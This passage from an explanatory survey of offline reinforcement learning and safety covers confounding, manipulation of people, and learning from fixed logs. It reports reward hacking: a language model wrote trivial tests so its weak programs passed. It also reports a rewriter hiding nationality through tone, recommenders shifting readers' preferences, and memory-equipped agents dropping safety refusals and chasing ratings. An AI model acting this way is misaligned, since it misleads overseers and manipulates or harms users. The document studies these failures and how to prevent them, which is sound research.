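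If the model then takes the expert's place without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. But it predicts a prize with probability 1, because every choice in its data revealed the prize's location. The true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. They distinguish it from confounding in observational data because the model's predictions about the expert are correct, and the error arises only when the model substitutes its own action for the expert's.

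Their solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which is evidence about what happens next but not about what was already true. In the box game, the odds on the prize's location then stay even until a box is opened. This requires knowing which variables cause which, and it may not be possible to learn that from a log of actions and outcomes.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment with a padlock. The experts in the data knew the combination and always got it right the first time. An agent trained on their games didn't know the combination, but it acted as though it had opened the lock. Further training on the agent's own attempts reduced the delusion, but it also let the agent's behavior affect its training data again, which offline training prevents.

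### Crediting actions with luck

Some offline methods train a model to predict the logged action from the state and the return that followed. At deployment, an operator specifies a high return and the model outputs the action that usually preceded one. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this approach fails when outcomes depend on chance.

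In their example, a data-collecting policy chooses equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1. Among the records with a return of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time:

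(2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The safe action alone would have earned 1. More data can't correct this, because selecting records by their return removes the gambles that lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if chance events are as likely in the records selected for that goal as in the environment itself. Their method groups records by features that don't depend on chance and labels each group with its average return. In the gambling task it earned the maximum of 1.0, while a Decision Transformer earned about 0. It also did better at Connect Four (0.99 against 0.8) and the number puzzle 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

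The more recent *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successful attempts never lowers the probability of success. The gambling example is consistent with this theorem if success means a return of exactly 1, which the original policy achieves half of the time and the imitator five times in six. The imitator does badly only because this definition of success ignores the size of the losses, and Russo warns that return thresholds can create this kind of mismatch. Even with the right definition, the improvement may be tiny. When two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better action.

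### Recording probabilities and randomizing actions

The most direct remedy for confounding is to log the probability with which the collector chose each action, given everything it used to decide. Training can then weight each record by

π(a | x) / β(a | x, u)

Here β is the collector's probability for action a, π is the new policy's probability, x is the information available to both, and u is the information only the collector had. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study cases where the log includes u but the new policy won't have it at deployment. They show that the denominator must still include u, and that omitting it generally gives a wrong estimate of the new policy's value.

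In the frozen prisoner's dilemma with p = 0.9, the policy cooperates after a defection with probability 0.1. When the learner evaluates constant cooperation, a record of cooperating after a defection has a weight of 10, while a record of cooperating after cooperating has a weight of about 1.1. The weighted averages are 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, the same as with a coin toss. The log can omit the previous action as long as it includes the probability of each action taken.

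The collector has to record these probabilities when it chooses each action. Estimates made later from the incomplete log would put both actions at half of the time, and the resulting weights would correct nothing. Frozen software has an advantage here because it can save its exact probabilities, unlike human decision-makers such as doctors.

Weighting also fails if the collector never tries some action in some situation. At p = 1, for example, no record shows what happens when the agent cooperates after defecting. If an action is rare, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate. In Rhee's stroke data, the effective sample size after weighting was 0.21%, so the method was unusable.

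Randomized collection guarantees some data on every action and breaks the link between actions and hidden causes, even if those causes are unknown. But it requires deliberately making some inferior choices, which may be acceptable for news articles but not in intensive care. Where randomization is impossible, analysts can use a recorded trace of the hidden factor, or an outside influence that affects outcomes only through the action. Liao and colleagues combine both approaches, but the assumptions behind them may be hard to verify. Analysts can also calculate how much hidden factors of up to a given strength could change the estimate. If the range is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the estimate without new data.

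Randomization doesn't solve every problem of this kind. The policy in Paster and colleagues' gambling example already chose its actions at random, but the model trained on its log still treated lucky outcomes as the result of choosing to gamble. Randomization also doesn't remove real effects. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 trained on coin-toss data from the prisoner's dilemma will still learn to cooperate, because cooperating does raise the next reward.

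## What can a policy trained on a log still do to people and its environment?

A policy trained on a log can still learn to steer people, because the log records how people responded to earlier actions. For example, a news site's log may show that readers click more after certain articles. The independence condition prevents the learner from changing this evidence, but it doesn't limit how the learner uses the evidence when serving readers.

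### Passing a plate

Some of the best evidence comes from *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023), in which people played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked with trained agents. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

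The log came from pairs of human players, who played 20 games of 1,200 steps under the normal rules and five more in which one player, without the other knowing, also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. Hong and colleagues then gave their agents goals that the players hadn't had. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. In another, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes. To train the agents for these goals, the researchers changed the rewards in the log but kept the recorded moves. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log.

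Ten people then played with the trained agents, for 30 games of 400 steps in each combination of kitchen and training method. The offline agent scored higher than agents that imitated the whole log or only the ten best games. It also outscored an agent trained by self-play among a population of programs, which requires a simulator of the kitchen.

In the kitchen where the partner's deliveries counted double, the offline agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found that this strategy never occurred in the log, though parts of it did, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and leaving it on a counter.

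Q-learning can combine such parts because it values an action by the state it leads to. Suppose a player in one game puts a plate down near their partner and earns no reward. In another game, a player finds a plate nearby and delivers a soup five steps later, for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, having a plate near the partner is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Putting one there a step earlier is therefore worth about 0.53, even though it earned nothing in the first game. An imitator would rarely put the plate down, because the players rarely did.

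The agent's score was much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues interpret as improving coordination. The increase is weak evidence on its own, because nobody can deliver anything until the first soup has cooked.

### Changing a partner's strategy

A second study tested whether an agent could change its partner's strategy for the rest of the game, as well as the partner's next move. Hong and colleagues chose kitchens where the players could block each other's way, and doubled the reward for soups made only of tomatoes. They recorded 20 new games in each kitchen, in which one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they lacked some information. This encouraged the informed players to try to influence their partners, so this log, unlike the first, probably contained examples of influence.

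The researchers first trained a network to summarize the partner's current strategy in a few numbers, based on the last few steps of play. It learned the summary by trying to predict what would happen next. They then ran conservative Q-learning with the summary as an extra input. The resulting agent blocked its partner's path to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, then returned to its own work. It scored higher than agents trained by imitation or ordinary offline learning, and higher than an agent that received the same history without a separate network to summarize it.

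The agent's better score with human partners seems to have come from changing what those partners did, rather than from being a better cook. When Hong and colleagues paired each agent with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, whatever the agent did, all of the agents scored about the same.

The evidence comes from only ten people playing a simple game, and the influence was mostly benign because both players shared the score. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability could do harm if the agent had the wrong objective, and give recommender systems as an example.

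### Recommenders trained live and from logs

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned, through live interaction with simulated readers, to strengthen their existing views by showing them opposing articles. The strategy also worked on four types of reader that weren't used in training. But a simple policy that recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stayed with the most successful source got about as much reward. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy could learn it from a log alone.

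Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender directly on simulated readers and another from a log. In their simulation, readers' preferences are positions on a circle, and readers drift toward preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy. Readers at some positions choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The log held 10,000 interactions of ten steps each between readers and a mixture of other policies. The researchers trained a network on three-quarters of it to predict readers' choices, then trained the second recommender using only the network's predictions.

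They scored each recommender by how well its recommendations matched readers' preferences at the time, and by how well the same recommendations matched the preferences readers had started with:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, trained live | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon, trained live | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, trained from the log | 6.40 | −1.24 |
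| Long-horizon with a penalty, trained from the log | 5.48 | 5.61 |

The recommender trained from the log produced less engagement than the one trained live, but it didn't protect readers' original preferences, and did even worse than the live-trained one by that measure. The myopic recommender also shifted readers' preferences, though less than the long-horizon ones did.

Developers can also use the network trained on the log to estimate how a new policy would shift readers' preferences before any reader encounters the policy, then penalize the shift during training. Carroll and colleagues did this by also rewarding recommendations that suited readers' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random articles. The penalized policy scores high in the last column partly because it was trained on that measure, and the penalty reduced engagement somewhat.

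These numbers don't predict how large the effect would be on a real site. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a simulation in which reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to shift preferences, and they gave their network the rule linking preferences to choices. Real readers' preferences are more complicated, and learning how those preferences change might take far more data.

### Where an episode ends

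In these experiments, the influence increased reward within a single episode. Whether training also favors influence on later visits depends on where the designers end the episode.

Suppose the news site can fill a reader's Monday visit in one of two ways. A varied selection gets 10 clicks on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. Transfer rumors get only 8 on Monday, but they give the reader a taste for more, leading to 13 clicks on Tuesday. If each visit is a separate episode, the varied selection wins by 10 to 8. If the designers join the two visits and discount Tuesday's clicks by 0.9, the totals are:

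Varied selection: 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

Transfer rumors: 8 + 0.9 × 13 = 19.7

Training on the same log now favors the rumors, as it would with any discount factor above 2/3 between visits. Joining the visits into one episode turns the effect on Tuesday's clicks from cross-episode influence into part of the return, which training maximizes.

In Q-learning, a designer can join the visits with a very small change to the code. The algorithm normally estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but on the last record of an episode it uses the reward alone. The change is to treat Monday's last record like any other, with the start of Tuesday's visit as the next state.

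The Chinese video app Kuaishou uses a system that joins visits in this way. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, treat all of a user's sessions as one endless episode. The goal is to minimize the time that users stay away between sessions:

T(1) + γ T(2) + γ² T(3) + …

T(i) is the gap after session i. The discount applies only between sessions, so a video early in a long session gets as much credit for the user's return as one near the end.

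Cai and colleagues tested a basic version in a simulator built from logs. Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 cut the average gap between sessions from 2.001 to 1.961 days and raised the share of users returning the next day from 59.6% to 60.1%. The difference is small partly because the objective includes the gap before the next session even at γ = 0, so the test compared looking one session ahead with looking many sessions ahead. In a live test of the full system, users eventually opened the app 0.45% more often than with an older method. People may come back because the videos are better or because the app has changed their tastes, and the reward is the same in both cases.

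*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent music recommender, trained entirely on logs. Training treats each unbroken run of recommended tracks as a separate episode, so a recommendation gets credit if the listener likes later tracks in the same run, but not if the listener likes more tracks the next day. The recommender's input still includes the listener's earlier sessions, so information passes from one episode to the next.

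Short episodes don't guarantee that training ignores a user's later visits, because the reward may still depend on them. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) ends each episode with the session but includes in the reward how often the user returns. *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (2024) trains a Decision Transformer offline to improve both immediate feedback and retention. A designer who wants training to ignore later visits must therefore check what the reward measures as well as where the episode ends.

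A closed log satisfies the independence condition no matter how the designers divide it into episodes. The division affects only which consequences count in training. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, an agent can't learn a form of influence that takes at least N steps if its training horizon is shorter than N steps. But even a one-step horizon can leave some incentives to influence people.

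### Limiting credit within an episode

A method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits credit between the steps of a single episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. This is an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each of which is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the whole return. In state s, MONA instead chooses the action a that maximizes:

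r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. The first reward did not require the tests to cover the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

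MONA used exactly the same rewards, but the reward for the program was no longer credited to the tests. The model scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues report that both models tried the trick during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

MONA lets an agent gather its own data but gives an action no credit for the rewards that follow it. Offline training gives full credit for later rewards, as estimated from the log, and instead prevents the agent from adding to its data. Under MONA, the Overcooked agent would have learned to pass the plate only if an overseer had recognized in advance that this would help. Designers could combine the two restrictions, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that offline training leaves time for slow, careful approvals, such as those from a research team.

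MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top Go players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

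In another of their experiments, an agent learned to steer a frozen policy. The agent had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and the researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. A frozen model then decided on each rewritten application, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval for the rewriting. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Freezing the model kept it from changing, but it still responded to what the agent wrote, much as the human cooks responded to the plate.

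In MONA, approval should not depend on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced another experiment from the original MONA paper, in which an agent moving blocks on a grid can collect extra rewards by blocking a camera. It also began testing learned approval signals, because MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval relies more on observed outcomes.

### Frozen weights and changing behavior

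A policy's behavior can change even while its parameters, or *weights*, stay fixed. If the policy takes a record of recent events as input, it may act differently as the record grows. If the record spans several episodes, the policy's actions in one episode can affect its behavior in the next.

Offline training can produce a policy that improves in this way. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved the complete history of each run. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each action in these histories from the several episodes before it. Because the agents improved during each run, the network had to learn how an agent gets better to predict their actions accurately.

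After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and gave it new tasks. In one, it had to find an invisible key in a dark room and then an invisible door. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions. As the network's own attempts filled its *context*, the recent events it receives as input, it improved from episode to episode until it was close to optimal, mostly on combinations it had never seen.

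A network trained only on expert play, with no record of the experts learning, failed to improve in most of the tasks. Improvement also depended on the length of the context, beginning to appear at about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four.

The network was trained only to imitate a closed log, with no reward for good results in later episodes. Yet it explored in early episodes and used what it found in later ones. The experiment provides no evidence about influence on people, because the tasks reset after every episode and only information carried over. But it does show that a policy can keep adapting after its weights are frozen and an episode ends. Research on the method continues, for example in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026).

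Many language-model agents also have a persistent memory, which lasts longer than the context of a single task. The agent saves notes or records of past tasks, and software retrieves the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. If m(k) is the content of the memory before task k, the loop is:

m(k) → actions → people's responses → m(k+1)

A company could train an agent entirely on a closed log, freeze its weights, and still let it influence its own later behavior by giving it a memory. The agent's actions affect what data enter the memory, and the memory affects what the agent does next. This resembles the training loop that offline learning cuts, except that the data change the memory instead of the weights.

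In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarize the strategies it had found. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context, it refused only 54.4%, even though its weights hadn't changed.

Another test gave seven language models memories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the ratings each action had received. The 40 test cases were designed so that repeating a highly rated type of action would harm the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made this kind of mistake in more than 60% of cases, but none of the models made it without the memories.

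Shao and colleagues wrote these memories themselves, so the test shows how models use misleading experience but not how often they would accumulate it. They also ran a customer-service agent that built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its behavior was stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, the agent had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. This is a single simulated run, but it shows how a policy with frozen weights can come to pursue ratings in a way it did not learn in training.

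Telling the agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the average rate of harmful actions in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Erasing the memory and context between episodes would prevent them from affecting later episodes at all, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned. An agent that can save files or post online might still find its own notes later, just as changes to the Android phones described earlier persisted between episodes.

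## Why does learning from another policy's data go wrong?

The Overcooked agent learned from a log to pass plates, but many agents learn much less from fixed data, and some end up worse than the policy that produced it. Offline training is attractive for safety because the learner's behavior can't affect its training data. That also causes these failures, because the learner's mistakes never appear in the data and so training can't correct them.

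Performance suffers in two ways. *State mismatch* occurs when the trained policy is in use. Small errors lead the policy into states that the log doesn't cover, where it hasn't learned what to do. *Extrapolation error* occurs during training, because the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that the log contains rarely or never, and it then favors the ones it has overestimated. A Q-learning agent faces both problems, while a policy that only copies logged actions faces only state mismatch because it never estimates values.

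### Errors that add up over an episode

*Behavior cloning* trains a policy to imitate an expert's recorded actions. A driving policy trained this way might steer slightly wrong and drift toward the edge of the road. Expert drivers seldom do this, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. The policy is then likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the situations in its training data.

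Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Suppose a clone chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps (its *horizon*). If errors had no lasting effect, the clone would make Tε mistakes per episode on average. In the worst case, though, a single error leaves the clone lost for the rest of the episode. An error at the first step then costs T mistakes, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on, for a total of roughly:

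ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the clone makes about 5 mistakes per episode instead of 0.1. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes. Ross and colleagues give T²ε as the general upper limit on the clone's loss in performance, and cite problems where this loss does grow with the square of the episode length.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") remedies this by gathering data in the states that the learner itself reaches. It first trains a clone on the expert's recordings. It then lets the clone act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the clone reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where T is the number of steps and ε is now the error rate in states that the learners themselves visit.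 The factor u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

DAgger gets this improvement by giving the learner some influence over its future training data. The expert still provides every action label, but the learner's parameters determine which states the expert labels.

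### When cloning does better

The quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the number of recorded episodes, n, instead of from a given error rate per step. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of episodes. The candidate will match all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the designers are choosing among N candidates, the recordings will therefore probably rule out every candidate for which p is much larger than log(N)/n, however long the episodes are. A departure can cost at most one episode's reward, which is T if each step pays up to 1. The expected loss is then at most about:

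T × log(N)/n

The reward a clone loses grows in proportion to the episode length T, as DAgger's loss does in favorable cases. If the total reward for an episode has a fixed limit, the loss doesn't depend on episode length. Foster and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, where clones lost no more reward in long episodes than in short ones.

The result depends on several assumptions. One of the candidates must be the expert's own policy, and training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy more when it assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. The candidates must also use the same parameters at every step. If they use a separate policy for each step, log(N) grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random. If the clone lacks some of the expert's information, like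 the learners misled by hidden causes earlier, there may be no candidate that matches the expert.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make cloning errors much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of common cloning methods can then grow exponentially with the horizon, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent it. This is a worst case, and clones of Foster and colleagues' walking robot showed no such growth even though its actions are also continuous. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the proof to argue for changing how the data are collected, since a different learning procedure can't always avoid the problem.

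Recent robotics research supports this advice. *RECALL* (2026) found that, with the same tasks and amount of new data, adding human demonstrations from states where a robot policy was uncertain to its training helped more than adding demonstrations from the start of the task (p = 0.0001). The gain was smaller when the researchers kept the data scaling from the original training.

Reinforcement learning agents also depend on data close to their own behavior. Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, trained simulated robots only on experience that was at least a certain number of episodes old. The robots performed worse as this minimum age increased. Islam and colleagues attribute this to state mismatch, but older policies also chose different actions, so the test can't separate the effects of state mismatch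 from those of extrapolation error.

### Overestimates that nobody checks

For each log entry, Q-learning moves Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from action a in state s, toward a target based on the reward r and the next state s′:

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over every action a′ available in the next state, including actions the log doesn't contain for that state. For those actions, Q is only an extrapolation from other states and actions. Computing one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

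Suppose that state A leads to state B with a reward of 0, and that the episode ends after one action at B. The logged action at B gives a reward of 1. Another action, which never appears in the log, gives a reward of 0, but the network estimates its value at 3. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State and action | Best achievable return | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B, logged action | 1 | 1 |
| B, unlogged action | 0 | 3 |
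| A, moving to B | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The maximum at B selects the false estimate, so the target at A is 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, instead of 0.9. When the policy is deployed, it moves to B and takes the worthless action, although the log contains many examples of a better one. A longer log from the same source wouldn't help, because it would still contain no examples of the worthless action.

One live trial would correct the error. The agent would try the action, receive 0 and replace its estimate of 3. The maximum at B would fall to 1 and the target at A to 0.9. (A network adjusts its estimates gradually, so in practice it might need several trials.)

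The estimates don't have to be too high on average for this to happen. Suppose ten unlogged actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The average error is zero, but the highest of the ten estimates will be 1 unless all ten are too low, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. Five steps before B, the false estimate of 3 still gives a predicted return of 1.77, when the best possible return is 0.59.

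Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They point out that optimistic value estimates can be useful online, because the agent tries actions it knows little about and corrects its estimates from the results, but offline it never gets those results to correct them.

The simplest cause of error is an action missing from the log. The log may also have so few examples of an action that a lucky outcome looks typical. Even with enough examples, a network trained to fit all the data will mostly fit the log's most common actions, and may have large errors on the ones the new policy prefers. Reweighting the examples can help, but only for actions that the log contains.

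### Three logs for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. It trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. Each learner trained only on data from another DDPG agent.

The first log contained all one million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random noise added to that agent's actions so that the log would cover many situations. The learner's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed much worse than the agent that produced the data.

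In another test, the two agents trained at the same time on the same growing store of experience, but only one added to it. The agent that didn't act did much worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference between the two agents' initial policies was enough to cause severe extrapolation error.

Another experiment trained the learner on a million steps of play by a fully trained expert. The learner soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, because it overestimated their value. Its estimates then grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data can therefore be poor for Q-learning, because it contains almost no evidence that bad actions are bad.

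*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar problems in Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single behavior policy did worse than both an online agent and the behavior policy itself. Extrapolation is still the usual explanation. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives it as the reason offline methods commonly keep the new policy close to actions that the data support.

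### Two learners, one actor

The experiment with two agents and one store of data suggests a way to measure how much worse an agent learns when it doesn't choose its own data. Ostrovski and colleagues developed it into a series of tests that they call *tandem* reinforcement learning, in which one agent chooses the data that both learn from. They modeled the tests on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

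In the main test, the active and passive agents had the same network design and learning algorithm, and trained on identical batches in the same order. They differed only in their random starting parameters and in which one played the game. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent.

After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the active agent's data, averaged over the games. Their value estimates were usually similar for the actions the active agent favored, but less so for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training. Disagreement does little harm in games like Pong, where many moves have no lasting consequences, and the passive agent did well in Pong.

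To test whether bootstrapping was the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive agent use targets computed by the active agent's networks. This eliminated its overestimates relative to the active agent but improved its play only slightly. The active agent learned well from the same targets, so bootstrapping amplified the problem in these games but wasn't the main cause.

The contents of the data mattered more. The active agent usually took the action it rated highest, but sometimes moved at random. The more often it moved at random, the closer the passive agent's score came to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, presumably because it doesn't add new actions to the log. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past play mostly delayed its decline. Extra training on the same data made it worse, so the problem wasn't too little training.

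The network's tendency to generalize also mattered. A table can store a separate value for every state and action, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update for a common action can also change the estimates for rare ones. When the passive agent used the active agent's first four layers and trained only the fifth and last, it played as well as the active agent. In another test, the passive agent was trained to match the active agent's estimates for every action, including those not taken, and the performance gap between them became much smaller and closed in some games.

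A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), found that the passive agent's internal representation also had a lower rank than the active agent's, meaning its features varied in fewer independent ways. This fits the idea that the passive network generalizes too much, but doesn't establish whether the lower rank causes the excess generalization or results from it.

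### A copy that forgets what it knew

The frozen-policy version, in which an exact copy of a frozen player trains on that player's data, is the most relevant to AI safety because it matches the frozen collector that can satisfy the independence condition. Its result is also the hardest to explain away, because the copy started out playing as well as the original and had unlimited data from the policy it started with. The copy could have kept its score by changing nothing, yet it soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

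This may happen because the data include few examples of the actions the frozen policy doesn't favor. Suppose a game has 18 actions and the frozen policy moves at random 1% of the time. Each action other than its favorite then appears only about once in every 1,800 visits to a state. Training keeps the copy's estimate for the favorite accurate but does little to correct the estimates for the others, which shift as the network's parameters change. If one of them rises above the estimate for the favorite, the copy switches to that action. If the action is worse, an agent collecting its own data would try it and record the bad result. The frozen policy keeps making its old choice, so the data rarely include that result.

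The copy also got worse when it trained on a frozen store of the last million steps of play, though more slowly. Those steps came from several successive versions of the agent, so they probably included more variety than endless play by one version. In another test, the player repeatedly trained for a million steps and then returned to its old parameters. The copy did better with this player than with a completely frozen one, but about as well as with the frozen store.

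The copy failed even without Q-learning's maximum. Ostrovski and colleagues trained it, without bootstrapping, to predict the returns that the frozen policy received. Its predictions became accurate on the frozen policy's data, but a policy that chose the actions with the highest predicted returns still failed catastrophically, because the predictions for rare actions were wrong. A network that started from random parameters also learned to predict the returns accurately, but it never played better than random. A low prediction error on logged data is therefore weak evidence that a policy based on those predictions will work.

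The collapse was much less severe when the frozen policy made more random moves, or when only the last layer of the copy's network kept learning. Ostrovski and colleagues' working conjecture is that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something strongly restrains it. Their main agents used an algorithm designed for online learning, without the safeguards that offline methods add, so the experiments don't show that freezing the policy that collects the data would ruin every learner.

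### A little data of one's own

Adding a small amount of an agent's own data to its training fixes much of the problem. Ostrovski and colleagues had both tandem agents play and store their experience separately, then mixed some of the second agent's own experience into its training data. The performance gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data was the second agent's own, and disappeared when half of it was.

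*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem test with DreamerV3, a different kind of agent. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy entirely on the model's predictions. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as a route that leads to a reward only in the model. An active agent would take the route, discover the mistake and correct the model.

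Across 31 tasks in simulated robotics and simple games, agents that didn't gather their own data often did worse than those that did. In one maze, the active agent reached the goal, but its tandem partner, which learned from the active agent's log, did not. Chen and colleagues counted how often the places along each agent's final path appeared in the log. The median was 650 visits for the active agent and 37 for the tandem partner, which had strayed into parts of the maze that the log barely covered. Giving the tandem partner the active agent's exact world model helped a lot in some tasks and little in others, so the policy was partly at fault.

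An offline agent generally recovered the active agent's performance when it gathered 10% as much data as the log contained. A version that gathered data only when needed used 5.67% on average. It compared the world model's error on the agent's own test runs with the error on logged data, and collected more experience whenever the ratio rose above 1.35. The actual saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because each check also required the agent to act in the environment.

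Even a 6% share of self-generated data breaks the independence condition. A collector that gathers more varied data can help without breaking it. Chen and colleagues rewarded one collector for visiting situations where several predictive models disagreed. Offline agents trained on its data generally outperformed a task policy that the collector had trained along the way, and in some tasks they matched ordinary online agents. But on difficult tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and combining exploration and task rewards worked better. Training only on the later, more skilled half of a log made performance worse.

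The random recommendations that guard against hidden causes would also improve the coverage of a news site's log.

### Problems that no fixed log can solve

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves that, for some problems, no algorithm can make up for a fixed log, even under assumptions that otherwise strongly favor the offline learner. The value of every action under the best policy is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. For each state and action in the log, it learns the exact reward and the exact probability of every next state, as if it had infinite data. The log is also the best that someone could design knowing every problem that might come up, but not which one will. The only handicap is that the designer must decide what to record before seeing any results.

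Even so, in tasks with an infinite horizon and a discount factor of γ, the amount of data required can grow roughly as:

(1/(1 − γ))ᵈ

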